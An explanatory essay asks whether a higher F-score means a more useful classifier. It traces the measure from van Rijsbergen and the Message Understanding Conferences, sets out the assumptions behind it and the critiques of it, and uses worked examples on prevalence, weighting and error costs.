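# Does a higher F-score mean a more useful classifier?

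## What the F-score measures and why it was taken to track usefulness

The F-score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier picks out the items of one class. A classifier is a system that learns from examples to assign items to classes, usually two. A bank might use one to sort card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, and a hospital might use one to sort scans by whether they show a tumour. The class the system is meant to find, such as fraud or tumours, is the positive class, and everything else is negative.

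Researchers rank classifiers by F-score, and engineers adjust them to raise it. The people who depend on a classifier want other things, such as less fraud or fewer hours lost to false alarms. Usefulness here means benefits like these, which people can measure or value without knowing the F-score. Whether a higher F-score makes a classifier more useful is an empirical question, but researchers have mostly assumed that it does.

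### Two systems and one score

Most classifiers give each item a score, such as an estimated probability that a payment is fraudulent, and label the item positive if the score is above a threshold that the system's operator sets. Lowering the threshold flags more payments, which catches more fraud but also delays more honest customers.

To test a classifier at a given threshold, researchers run it on items whose true class they know and count four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a positive item that the classifier flagged, and a false positive (FP) is a negative item that it flagged. A false negative (FN) is a positive item that it missed, and a true negative (TN) is a negative item that it did not flag. The table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

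In a hypothetical example, two systems, A and B, classify a test set of 1,000 items, 100 of them positive. The set's prevalence, or share of positive items, is 10%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 60 |
| False positives | 60 | 5 |
| False negatives | 10 | 40 |
| True negatives | 840 | 895 |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.923 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| F1 | 0.720 | 0.727 |

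Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP). System A flags 150 items, of which 90 are positive, so its precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of truly positive items that the system flags, TP / (TP + FN), which for system A is 90 out of 100. The usual form of the F-score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

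The harmonic mean of two numbers is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, and it is closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average is. In the version on the right, false positives and false negatives have the same weight, and true negatives do not appear. System A scores 180/250, or 0.720, and system B scores 120/165, or 0.727.

System B has a slightly higher F1 than system A. Replacing A with B would give 55 fewer false alarms but miss 30 more positive items. If the items are scans and a missed tumour goes untreated, that looks like a terrible trade. If the positives are junk messages and the system deletes whatever it flags, saving 55 legitimate messages may be well worth having 30 more junk messages in the inbox. A and B could even be the same classifier at two thresholds. Which is more useful depends on facts that are not in the table.

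A weighted version, F-beta, makes room for some of those facts:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

The score favours recall when beta is above 1 and precision when beta is below 1. With beta at 2, system A scores 0.818 and system B scores 0.645. With beta at 0.5, A scores 0.643 and B scores 0.833. The order flips at a beta of about 1.02, so by these scores an evaluator who cares even slightly more about recall than about precision should pick A, which F1 ranks second.

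### The assumption in van Rijsbergen's textbook

The formula comes from information retrieval, the study of systems that search collections of documents. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the chapter *Evaluation* of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, wrote that the purpose of evaluation is to give users the data to decide whether they want a retrieval system and whether it will be worth its cost. Van Rijsbergen used "benefit" to mean much more than obtaining relevant documents, and admitted that studies of benefit were hard to interpret.

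Van Rijsbergen took over a list of six things to measure that the retrieval researcher Cyril Cleverdon had drawn up in 1966: how much of the relevant matter the collection covers, how long the user waits, how the system presents its output, how much effort the user must spend, recall, and precision. Evaluators supposedly had little trouble measuring the first four. Recall and precision were an attempt to measure what the field called effectiveness, the ability to retrieve relevant documents while holding back the rest.

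Van Rijsbergen assumed that "the more effective the system the more it will satisfy the user", and that precision and recall are sufficient to measure effectiveness. His chapter offers no experimental evidence for either assumption. He presents both as working premises of the field and notes that researchers had long debated whether precision and recall were the right quantities.

Van Rijsbergen was also open about the difficulty of combining precision and recall. A physicist can use a scale to find which of two masses is heavier, but no comparable test shows that one pair of precision and recall values is better than another. He therefore postulated an ordering and added assumptions about how users would trade precision against recall. From these he derived a measure called E, which equals one minus the F-score.

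The wish for a single number predates the F-score. The chapter quotes a 1967 report by Swets, who had a background in signal detection and wanted a measure that would rank all systems on one scale with a true zero and a maximum. A buyer could then ask, "Shall we pay X dollars for Y units of effectiveness?" Swets also required that the measure not depend on how readily a system retrieves items. F1 is a single number but fails this requirement, because it changes when the threshold moves. Swets's own proposal, which compared recall with the share of non-relevant documents retrieved, was never generally accepted in the field.

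### The Message Understanding Conferences

The F-score spread beyond document search through a competition, the Message Understanding Conferences, which tested systems that extract facts from text. At the fourth conference, MUC-4, held in McLean, Virginia, in June 1992, the systems processed reports of terrorist incidents and filled in templates with slots for perpetrators, targets and weapons. A scoring program, with some human help, compared each filled slot with an answer key.

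Chinchor (1992), in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, gave a practical reason for adopting van Rijsbergen's measure. Recall and precision often mattered equally but traded off against each other, which made the systems hard to rank. A system with 50% recall and 50% precision gets an F1 of 0.50, while one with 20% recall and 80% precision gets 0.32, although the ordinary average is the same for both. Chinchor wrote that favouring the balanced system "is exactly what we want from a single measure". The score reports included three versions of the measure, with equal weights, with precision twice as important as recall, and with recall twice as important as precision. The organisers thus knew that applications differ, but they argued for the measure as a way to rank systems, without reference to the intelligence analyst who might one day search the resulting database.

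The F-measure reportedly got its name by mistake. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) repeats an account, which goes back to the text-classification researcher David Lewis, that the MUC-4 organisers mistook a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition of the measure.

A year later, at MUC-5 in Baltimore in August 1993, an error rate replaced the F-measure as the official measure (Chinchor and Sundheim, 1993, *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*). The error rate is the number of wrong slots (incorrect, missing or spurious, with partly correct ones counting half) divided by the number of slots that the system filled or should have filled. Recall, precision and the F-measure remained as unofficial metrics to allow comparison with earlier years.

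One reason was that the F-measure, which the organisers had introduced to rank systems, had become the one figure everybody looked at. Reporting both recall and precision had made readers consider performance along more than one dimension and had shown the tension between missing and spurious data. Both advantages were being lost as readers focused on the single number. Chinchor and Sundheim also objected that recall and precision separate only two types of error, while extraction has three. A system can miss a fact, invent one, or put the wrong fact in the right slot, and the old metrics did not separate the last type from the other two. Finally, with some systems at or near 50%, they thought that counting errors would motivate developers more than counting successes.

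The error rate and the F-measure ranked the systems at MUC-5 in the same order, although the error rate showed statistically significant differences between four more pairs of systems. The two metrics can disagree in principle. Chinchor and Sundheim constructed three imaginary systems that all had an error rate of 73% but had F-measures of 30, 33 and 37. Both metrics compare a system's output with an answer key, so their agreement is not evidence that either tracks what customers would gain.

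### The spread into machine learning

The measure spread despite the demotion. By 1995, researchers were using it for text classification and for coreference, the task of working out which phrases refer to the same person or thing. Esuli and Sebastiani (2010) called F1 "a favourite measure" for information extraction. Researchers in computer vision and medical image analysis also adopted it. In medical image analysis, the same formula is also called the Dice coefficient and measures how much two outlined regions overlap.

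Christen and colleagues estimated how far the F-measure had spread by searching Google Scholar for four of its common names in each year from 1980 to 2021. They did the same for several other performance measures. Yearly mentions of the F-measure grew about a hundredfold, but all scientific publishing grew too, so its share of the mentions of all the metrics they searched for is more informative. That share fell between 1980 and 2000 and has risen since, most clearly in the last ten years of the data. The counts are rough. A match shows only that a paper contains the phrase, not that its authors ranked anything by the measure, and the researchers had to leave out one-word measures such as accuracy because those words are so common.

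They also found, from reading individual papers, that influential computer vision papers from 2009 to 2011 used the F-score without justifying it or citing its origin, and that a 2016 review of deep learning for pathology images did not discuss whether it suited the task. Authors who gave a reason often said that the measure was common in their discipline or that earlier work had used it.

### The reasons people give

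The first reason for using the F-score is convenience. Ranking seventeen systems in a committee requires a single number, as does running a program that tries thousands of settings and keeps the best.

A better argument is that accuracy, the share of all items a classifier labels correctly, can be high for a useless classifier when most items are negative. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2009), in *Evaluation in information retrieval*, point out that more than 99.9% of a collection is irrelevant to a typical query, so a search engine that returned nothing would be almost perfectly accurate. In the running example, a classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero. Adding 9,000 obviously negative items to the test raises system A's accuracy from 93.0% to 99.3% but leaves its F1 at 0.720. The blog post *F-measure versus accuracy* (2007) gives an everyday version of the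 intuition, that it makes sense to ask someone to find the Cokes but not the non-Cokes.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore true negatives depends on the task. Search engine users don't care how many irrelevant web pages were left out of their results. But Christen and colleagues note that people without cancer care a good deal whether a screening system correctly clears them, and F1 leaves out these correct clearances, which are true negatives.

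F1 also penalizes a classifier for neglecting either precision or recall. A classifier that flags all 1,000 items has perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, while F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.18. In a more extreme example from Manning and colleagues, one document in 10,000 is relevant and a system returns every document. The ordinary average is then about 50%, and the harmonic mean is 0.02%. These examples give a good reason to avoid the ordinary average, but not to prefer the harmonic mean to the geometric mean, which also penalizes imbalance between the two. They are also of little help with A and B, since neither is a degenerate system built to game the score.

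The last of the usual reasons for reporting the F-score, and probably the strongest in practice, is comparability with earlier papers. A researcher who reports a different measure instead cannot fill in the comparison table. Each paper that reports the F-score gives later researchers more reason to report it too, and the same argument would support any measure that had been adopted first.

All of these reasons are still in use. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), by researchers at Zhejiang University, presents a tool that looks for flawed tasks in the benchmarks on which developers train and test coding agents. The flawed tasks are the positive class, and in one part of the study they make up only 18 of 300. The researchers adopt F1 as the primary metric "because it balances precision and recall". Their results on those 300 tasks include a real counterpart of systems A and B. With one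 of the three language models they tried, an existing tool called SPICE reaches an F1 of 52.8% and a plain prompt to the model reaches 50.0%. The published scores imply that SPICE caught 14 of the 18 flawed tasks and threw out 21 sound ones, whereas the plain prompt caught 6 and threw out none. A developer with tasks to spare would want SPICE, but one who paid experts to write each task might well prefer the plain prompt. The researchers evidently saw the problem, because they report the share of sound tasks lost next to F1. They also trained a coding model on the tasks that their own tool kept, which tests usefulness without relying on F1.

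Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compare 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers meant to block unsafe text going into or out of a language model. They give their main results in F1, which they call "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". They explain that a high value means a model blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass, but the formula does not guarantee that safe content passes. In their data, 46% of the reasoning traces (the working notes a language model writes before it answers) are unsafe, so a guardrail that blocked every trace would have a precision of 0.46, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.63. That guardrail would be useless, yet it would outscore at least six of the 18 models, which scored below 0.60. Wu and colleagues also publish the rates of both types of error, where a reader would immediately notice a guardrail like this.

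### From a higher F1 to a more useful system

Anyone who concludes from B's higher F1 that B is more useful assumes that the labels are correct, that the test data resemble the items the system will classify, that the score weighs errors as the people affected would, and that those people benefit when there are fewer errors. Van Rijsbergen's chapter already contains a version of each assumption.

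Van Rijsbergen granted that relevance is subjective and that users disagree about it, but held that the differences were too small to invalidate experiments. Whether disagreements over labels matter depends on the size of the gap between the scores being compared. If the annotators wrongly labeled as negative just one item that A flagged and B did not, correcting the label gives system A a score of 0.725 and system B 0.723, which reverses their order. Such errors are plausible in the guardrail study, where three language models assigned most of the labels by majority vote, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some noise may remain.

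The assumption about data appears in the chapter as the field's general belief that a method which does well under many experimental conditions will probably do well in operation. F1 can differ between the two because precision depends on prevalence, the share of items that are positive. Suppose both systems keep the same error rates, so that A still catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags one negative in 15, while B catches 60% and wrongly flags one in 180. If half of all items are positive instead of a tenth, A's F1 rises to 0.92 and B's only to 0.75. If one item in a hundred is positive, A's F1 drops to 0.21 and B's to 0.56. A test set on which 57% of the prompts are unsafe, as in the guardrail study, therefore gives little indication of the same filter's F1 in a service where nearly everyone asks harmless questions. Test sets can also be easier than real use. The Zhejiang researchers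 kept only tasks on which all annotators agreed, which makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the doubtful cases that a working tool would have to decide.

Users differ most visibly in how they weight errors. Manning and colleagues observe that people who search the web want a first page full of relevant results and have no interest in seeing every relevant document, while paralegals and intelligence analysts want nearly everything and accept many irrelevant results. Van Rijsbergen provided beta so that the measure could reflect such differences. Yet most studies that use the measure on rare classes leave beta at 1, according to a 2016 survey that Christen and colleagues cite, and so apply the same weighting whatever the user needs.

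Even with good labels, realistic data and a sensible beta, a higher F-score is useful only if someone gains from the better output. Precision and recall are two of the six entries on Cleverdon's list; the others are coverage, waiting time, presentation and effort. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that users' happiness commonly depends very strongly on the interface's layout, clarity and responsiveness, which are separate from the quality of the results. The gain also depends on how much of the output people can act on. Suppose the 1,000 items are one day's payments and a fraud team can check 65 of them. The team finds 60 frauds if it checks system B's alerts, but an average of 39 if it checks a random 65 of system A's 150 alerts. With enough staff to check all 150, it finds 90.

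## What the formula assumes about users' preferences

Van Rijsbergen derived the F-score from an ordering of precision and recall pairs that he had to postulate. In *Evaluation* he concedes that a critic could challenge every property he gave the ordering. He defended the derivation by saying that it at least made the assumptions explicit.

### From an ordering to a scale

The derivation uses conjoint measurement, a theory for putting numbers on a quality that has two ingredients. According to *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014), the economist Debreu discovered it in 1959, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey did so independently in 1964. The theory starts from an observed ordering, such as people's judgements about which combinations they prefer, and gives the conditions under which numbers can represent it. Van Rijsbergen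 had no such judgements for search results, so he argued that the conditions were reasonable ones to expect. There are six:

- Weak order. A user can compare any two pairs of precision and recall, and the comparisons are transitive: anyone who rates X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also rates X at least as high as Z.
- Independence. A user who prefers a recall of 0.8 to a recall of 0.6 when precision is 0.9 has the same preference when precision is 0.2.
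- The Thomsen condition. Trades add up. Suppose that a rise in recall from low to middling makes up for a fall in precision from middling to low, and that a rise in recall from middling to high makes up for a fall in precision from high to middling. Then a rise in recall from low to high makes up for a fall in precision from high to low.
- Restricted solvability. The scales have no gaps. If one recall value makes a pair worse than some target and another makes it better, a value in between makes the two exactly equal.
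- Essential components. Precision and recall both matter, so changing either one while holding the other fixed can change effectiveness.
- The Archimedean property. No step on either scale is infinitely large compared with another.

Weak order and independence are the conditions a real person is most likely to break. Weak order rules out users who think two systems are not comparable. A fraud investigator who ignores a filter once nearly all its alerts are false breaks independence. At a precision of 0.02, the investigator does not care whether recall is 0.6 or 0.8, and independence would require the same indifference at a precision of 0.9.

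Van Rijsbergen measured effectiveness by precision and recall alone, so his measure depends on proportions of documents rather than absolute numbers. His chapter also describes an alternative that William Cooper proposed in 1968. Cooper distinguished between people who want one relevant document, a fixed number, a given proportion, or all of them, and counted the irrelevant documents each person would have to go through to get what they wanted. Recall matters little to someone who wants only one good document.

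If the six conditions hold, a theorem guarantees that there are two functions, f for recall and g for precision, such that a pair (R, P) is at least as good as another pair (R′, P′) exactly when

f(R) + g(P) ≥ f(R′) + g(P′)

A given ordering fixes f and g except for their zero points and common unit. But the conditions allow many orderings. If f(R) = R and g(P) = P, the sum ranks systems by the ordinary average of recall and precision. Using logarithms instead ranks them by the geometric mean, the square root of P × R. Using negative reciprocals, −1/R and −1/P, ranks them by the harmonic mean, which is F1.

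### Why the harmonic mean?

To narrow the choice, van Rijsbergen used what he called a model for the user. He assumed decreasing marginal effectiveness, meaning that a user may be willing to give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but not a second unit for a second. On a graph of precision against recall, the curves that join equally effective pairs then bow towards the origin. The ordinary average doesn't fit this assumption because its curves are straight lines, so the second trade affects it exactly as much as the first. The geometric mean does fit, as a small example shows.

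| Precision | Recall | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.686 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.686 |

Christen and colleagues make the same point about logarithms and conclude that the choice of reciprocals "seems arbitrary". Van Rijsbergen himself wrote that his model does not lead to a unique measure. He chose reciprocals because they met his conditions and had special cases that were simple to interpret.

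Using the geometric mean instead of F1 can change how systems rank. A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.45. A system with 0.5 for both scores 0.50 on either measure, so it ranks lower by the geometric mean and higher by F1. The derivation doesn't show which ranking users would prefer. Later surveys asked prospective users this question.

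*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a newer argument for the harmonic mean. It checks several scores against a set of axioms for ranking by performance. Every F-beta satisfies the axioms, but the ordinary average and the geometric mean of precision and recall do not.

The geometric mean of precision and recall behaves differently from F1, their harmonic mean, when a coin toss decides which of two classifiers handles each item. Suppose that 100 items are positive. One classifier flags 162 items and catches 90 positives, and another flags 72 and catches 60. Both have a geometric mean of 0.707. The mixture flags 117 items on average and catches 75 positives, which gives a lower geometric mean of 0.693. By contrast, mixing two classifiers with equal F1 gives a third with the same F1. That is a tidy property, but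 it is hard to see why a doctor or a fraud investigator would care whether a ranking has it.

*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) finds some circularity in the derivation, because precision and recall are already measures of effectiveness before the formula combines them. This objection does not invalidate the algebra, but a scale built from precision and recall cannot show that either of them measures what users want.

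Van Rijsbergen defined beta by the point at which a user would trade a small loss in precision for an equal gain in recall, or the reverse. With his formula, that point comes when recall is beta times precision, though the chapter prints the ratio upside down, as precision over recall. A user with a beta of 2 would therefore accept such a trade in either direction when recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.4. When recall and precision are equal, that user values a point of recall at four points of precision, because the rate of exchange depends on the square of beta. An evaluator who sets beta to 2 to express "recall matters twice as much" may be giving recall more weight than intended.

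A comparison needs none of these assumptions when one system has both higher precision and higher recall, because every ordering that meets van Rijsbergen's conditions then ranks that system higher. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* compares 18 systems and baselines that grouped web pages by which of several people with the same name they were about. The scores were purity and inverse purity, which play the roles of precision and recall for groupings. In only 28 of the 153 pairs did one system win at every weighting. The average gap in the balanced F-score was 0.12 in those pairs and 0.13 in the other 125, so a wide gap did not indicate that the winner would stay ahead if the weights changed. The paper also proves that no complete ranking of systems can be independent of the weights.

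### Do the weights depend on the system?

Christen and colleagues constructed results for two classifiers, called C and D here, with the same F1 on 1,000 items, 300 of them positive.

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 195 | 280 |
| False positives | 12 | 148 |
| False negatives | 105 | 20 |
| True negatives | 688 | 552 |
| Precision | 0.942 | 0.654 |
| Recall | 0.650 | 0.933 |
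| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Weight on recall, p | 0.592 | 0.412 |

Anyone who ranks by F1 is indifferent between C and D, and so accepts 136 more false alarms in exchange for 85 more hits. The next section compares this ratio with real costs.

The last row comes from a different way of writing F1. The number of true positives equals recall times the number of positive items, R × (TP + FN). It also equals precision times the number of flagged items, P × (TP + FP). The numerator of F1 is 2TP, so one TP can take the first form and the other TP the second:

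F1 = [R × (TP + FN) + P × (TP + FP)] / (2TP + FP + FN) = pR + (1 − p)P

where p = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN) = P / (P + R)

F1 is thus both the harmonic mean of precision and recall and a weighted arithmetic mean of the two. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, object that the weights differ from system to system. They argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the system being evaluated. They compare this to measuring one person's height in centimetres and another's in inches, then declaring the one with the larger number taller.

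C and D illustrate the objection. D scores higher, 0.819 to 0.769, when C's weights are applied to both, but C scores higher, 0.822 to 0.769, when D's weights are used instead.

The objection that F1's weights on precision and recall change from system to system holds only if F1 is read as an arithmetic average, as Hand and Christen acknowledge. The weights are constant when F1 is written in terms of reciprocals, because 1/F1 is half of 1/P plus half of 1/R for every system. The geometric mean can also be written as an arithmetic average with shifting weights, and so can any other mean whose curves of equal effectiveness bend. Constant weights in an arithmetic average would make those curves straight, so insisting on them means rejecting decreasing marginal effectiveness.

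The disagreement is about what users value. A constant weight on recall makes sense for a hospital that values the hundredth detected tumour exactly as much as the first, so F1 is the wrong measure there. F1's shifting weights suit a user who cares most about whichever of precision and recall is lower, because p, the weight on recall, is above one half exactly when recall is lower than precision.

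The arithmetic reading can also understate how strongly F1 favours whichever of precision and recall is lower. Christen and colleagues interpret p / (1 − p) as the importance of recall relative to precision, which is about 1.4 for C. But a change in recall also changes p, and including this effect makes the ratio (P/R)². A small gain in C's recall therefore raises F1 about 2.1 times as much as an equal gain in precision.

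To remedy this, Hand and Christen set the thresholds so that every system flags the same number of items, which makes p the same for all. They tried this on record linkage, the task of deciding which records in different databases refer to the same person or thing. On a collection of 1,295 records of machine learning publications, they compared four ways of weighting the authors, titles, venues and years. One was best when the weight on recall was below about 0.55, two others led at higher weights, and the fourth was never best. The usual plots of F1 against each system's own threshold did not show this, because a threshold of 0.7 can mean quite different things in two systems.

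Comparing systems that flag the same number of items also makes F1 unnecessary, because the system with the most true positives has the highest precision, recall and F1. This comparison suits a fraud team that can check a fixed number of alerts a day. It does not help someone who still has to decide how many alerts are worth checking, which was the choice between systems A and B.

A separate complaint is that F1 is not a share of anything. Precision and recall each estimate a probability, but their harmonic mean does not. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F**, proposed a transformed version, F-star:

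F-star = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1)

F-star is the share of items that are both positive and flagged, out of all items that are positive, flagged or both. For C and D it is 0.625, so five out of every eight such items are correct detections. That is easier to explain to a client than a harmonic mean. But F-star rises whenever F1 rises, so the two rank systems identically, and any objection to the ranking applies to both.

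### Leaving out the true negatives

F1 has no term for true negatives, but on a fixed test set their number still affects the score, because each negative item the classifier mislabels counts as a false positive. F1 does not account for the total number of negative items.

Suppose a screening programme detects 250 of 300 cancers and raises a false alarm for 100 healthy people. Its F1 is 0.769 whether it screened 700 healthy people or 100,000. A healthy participant's chance of a false alarm is one in seven in the smaller programme and one in a thousand in the larger one. That difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to attend.

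Leaving out true negatives is as harmless in record linkage as in web search. When a perfect method links two identical databases of 1,000 people, it finds 1,000 matches and correctly leaves 999,000 pairs unlinked, and nobody needs to look at those pairs. Biologists who compare organisms by shared characteristics have an even better reason to use the formula, because they could extend the list of characteristics that both organisms lack indefinitely.

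Hand and colleagues include fraud detection among the tasks where true negatives can be ignored, since the number of unflagged legitimate transactions can be huge. This case is less clear, because whether true negatives matter can depend on whose benefit the evaluator has in mind, even for a single system. An investigator who sees only the alerts can ignore the legitimate payments that went through. A customer of the same bank cares about the chance that it will block a legitimate payment, which depends on how many legitimate payments there are.

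### The effect of prevalence

As systems A and B showed, F1 also changes with prevalence when a classifier's error rates stay the same. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) writes the F-score in terms of recall, the false-positive rate (the share of negative items that the classifier flags) and the proportions of the two classes. For F1 the formula is

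F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × (1 − π) / π)

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is prevalence. The table follows one classifier, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, through four populations of 100,000 people.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.947 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.667 | 0.77 |
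| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 0.154 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

F1 falls from 0.92 in the first population, where prevalence is 50%, to 0.26 in the third, where it is 1%. The share of alerts that are false rises from about one in 19 to more than five in six. The drop in F1 reflects the extra work for staff who follow up false alerts, but it is not evidence that the classifier has become worse at telling the two classes apart.

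Van Rijsbergen warned that scores from different document collections can indicate which system satisfies its users more, but not which is better at retrieval, because relevant documents may be scarcer in one collection. An evaluator who compares an F1 of 0.80 from one paper with an F1 of 0.70 from another, on different data, cannot tell from the scores alone whether the gap comes from the systems or from a difference in prevalence.

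Prevalence affects rankings too. Piérard and colleagues show that F1 ranks classifiers in the same order as precision when positive items become very rare, and in the same order as recall when nearly all items are positive. At a fixed prevalence π, ranking by F1 is the same as ranking by r / (f + π / (1 − π)), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, whereas precision ranks by r / f. At a prevalence of 1%, the added term is about 0.01. That is small compared with false-positive rates of 0.05 or 0.10, so precision largely determines the order, but it is large compared with rates of 0.001, where recall still has a considerable effect.

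A beta of 1 therefore does not guarantee that precision and recall have equal influence on a ranking. Piérard and colleagues looked for the beta that gives them equal influence, which they defined as the one whose ranking is halfway between the precision and recall rankings. They measured the distance between two rankings by the number of swaps between neighbouring systems needed to turn one into the other. Using published results for about 60 methods of separating moving objects from the background in 53 videos, they found that the halfway beta ranged from 0.29 to 22.79, depending on the video, and was between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of them. The halfway beta is a fair compromise between the two rankings, but the calculation uses no information about what anyone wants from the videos, so there is no particular reason to think this beta is the most useful one.

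### Sebastiani's case against F1

Van Rijsbergen took precision and recall as given and asked how to combine them. Sebastiani's 2015 paper, *An Axiomatically Derived Measure for the Evaluation of Classification Algorithms*, started from the confusion matrix instead and proposed eight axioms for any measure of a classifier. He hoped that researchers would argue about the axioms, which are simple, and that agreement on measures would follow.

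| Axiom | Requirement | Does F1 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | Correcting any error raises the score | Not when there are no true positives |
| Continuous differentiability | The score changes smoothly with the counts | Not when there are no positive items and no flags |
| Strong definiteness | Every classifier has a score on every test set | Only by convention |
| Weak definiteness | If one classifier has a score on a test set, all do | Only by convention |
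| Fixed range | The best and worst possible scores are always the same | Yes |
| Robustness to chance | Random guessing has the same expected score on every test set | No |
| Robustness to imbalance | Flagging everything always earns the same score, as does flagging nothing | No |
| Symmetry | Swapping the two classes leaves the score unchanged | No |

Sebastiani considers monotonicity so fundamental that a measure without it is invalid. F1 violates it only when a classifier finds no true positives, because the score is then zero however many false positives there are. Once there is one true positive, correcting any error raises F1, so the violation would rarely affect a choice between two systems that anyone was considering.

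F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) when a test set has no positive items and the classifier correctly flags nothing. Some researchers count this as 1 and others as 0, and most do not say which they use. In Reuters-21578, a standard collection of news stories for text classification, 25 of the 115 classes normally used have no positive test items. Researchers often average F1 over all classes, so the scores for more than a fifth of the classes in that average can depend on an unstated convention.

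An individual F1 score is hard to interpret because F1 doesn't correct for chance and varies with the share of positive items. Tossing a coin for each item gives an F1 of about 0.50 when half the items are positive and about 0.02 when one in a hundred is. Flagging every item would score about 0.63 on the guardrail data and 0.75 when 60% of items are positive. These problems do not by themselves distort a comparison on a single test set, because the share of positives is the same for every system.

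Symmetry matters when neither class is the obvious target. One of Sebastiani's examples is deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. If C and D were classifiers for that task and Shakespeare were the positive class, they would tie at 0.769. With Marlowe as the positive class, C would score 0.922 and D 0.868. Sebastiani considers symmetry desirable but probably not fundamental. There is little reason to require it when detecting tumours or fraud.

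His proposed replacement, K, satisfies all eight axioms. When both classes are present,

K = recall + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of negative items that the classifier leaves unflagged. K is a variant of an older medical statistic called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, −1 for one that gets everything wrong, and 0 for flagging everything, flagging nothing or, on average, guessing. It also reverses the verdict on the first pair of systems: A scores 0.83 and B 0.59, although B has the higher F1.

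K also depends on assumptions about users' preferences. Each missed positive lowers K by one divided by the number of positive items, and each false alarm lowers it by one divided by the number of negative items. At a prevalence of 10%, one miss therefore counts as much as nine false alarms, and at 0.1% as much as 999. Some users may want that ratio, but the axioms give no reason to expect the relative harm of the two errors to follow prevalence in this way. The classifier in the prevalence table has a K of 0.85 in all four populations, including the last, where about 98 of every 100 alerts are false.

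## When the F-score agrees with the costs and benefits of a decision

A hospital choosing between systems A and B could leave precision and recall aside and add up the harm that each system's errors would do. If every miss does the same amount of harm, and so does every false alarm, the harm per item is the system's expected cost:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × FN + cost of a false alarm × FP) / number of items

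Errors can cost money, take up working time or damage health. Let r be the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. Given two systems' error counts on the same data, r alone determines which system does less harm. On the 1,000 test items, system A's errors do as much harm as 10r + 60 false alarms, and system B's do as much as 40r + 5. A has 30 fewer misses but 55 more false alarms, so it does less harm whenever r is above 55/30, or about 1.83.

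B has the higher F1, so choosing by F1 is right only for people whose r is below 1.83. Someone who would rather see a junk message than lose a legitimate one has an r below 1 and should take B. A hospital that considers a missed tumour as bad as nine false alarms should take A, because A's errors are as bad as 150 false alarms and B's are as bad as 365.

Real costs can include more than errors. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a measure for payment-card fraud in which the bank pays to investigate every flagged payment, whether or not it is fraudulent. By that measure, system A costs 150 investigations plus 10 missed frauds, and system B costs 65 investigations plus 40 missed frauds. A is then cheaper if a missed fraud costs more than 85/30, or about 2.83, times as much as an investigation. The measure still treats all frauds alike,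 although a bank loses far more on some than on others.

### The exchange rate hidden in F1

We can compare some systems without knowing the costs. If one system has no more misses and no more false alarms than another on the same data, and fewer of at least one, its expected cost is lower whatever r is. Its F1 is also higher, provided it finds at least one positive item. The comparison is difficult for pairs like A and B, where one system finds more positives but also raises more false alarms.

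F1 ranks such pairs using its own exchange rate between hits and false alarms. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged items plus the number of positive items. Suppose a system with an F1 of F flags k more items, of which h are positive. The numerator grows by 2h and the denominator by k, so F1 rises only if 2h/k is greater than F, which means that more than F/2 of the new items must be positive. Equivalently, F1 rises if the new items include fewer than (2 − F)/F false alarms per extra hit.

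| Current F1 | Share of the new items that must be positive | Most false alarms per extra hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 |

The same algebra applies to two systems that flag quite different items. At B's F1 of 0.727, the limit is 1.75 false alarms per extra hit. Moving from B to A adds 1.83 per extra hit, slightly over the limit, so A has the lower F1. Classifiers C and D tied at 0.769, where the limit is 1.6, because D's 136 extra false alarms for 85 extra hits are exactly 1.6 per hit. But for a hospital with an r of 9, C's errors are as bad as 957 false alarms, compared with 328 for D's.

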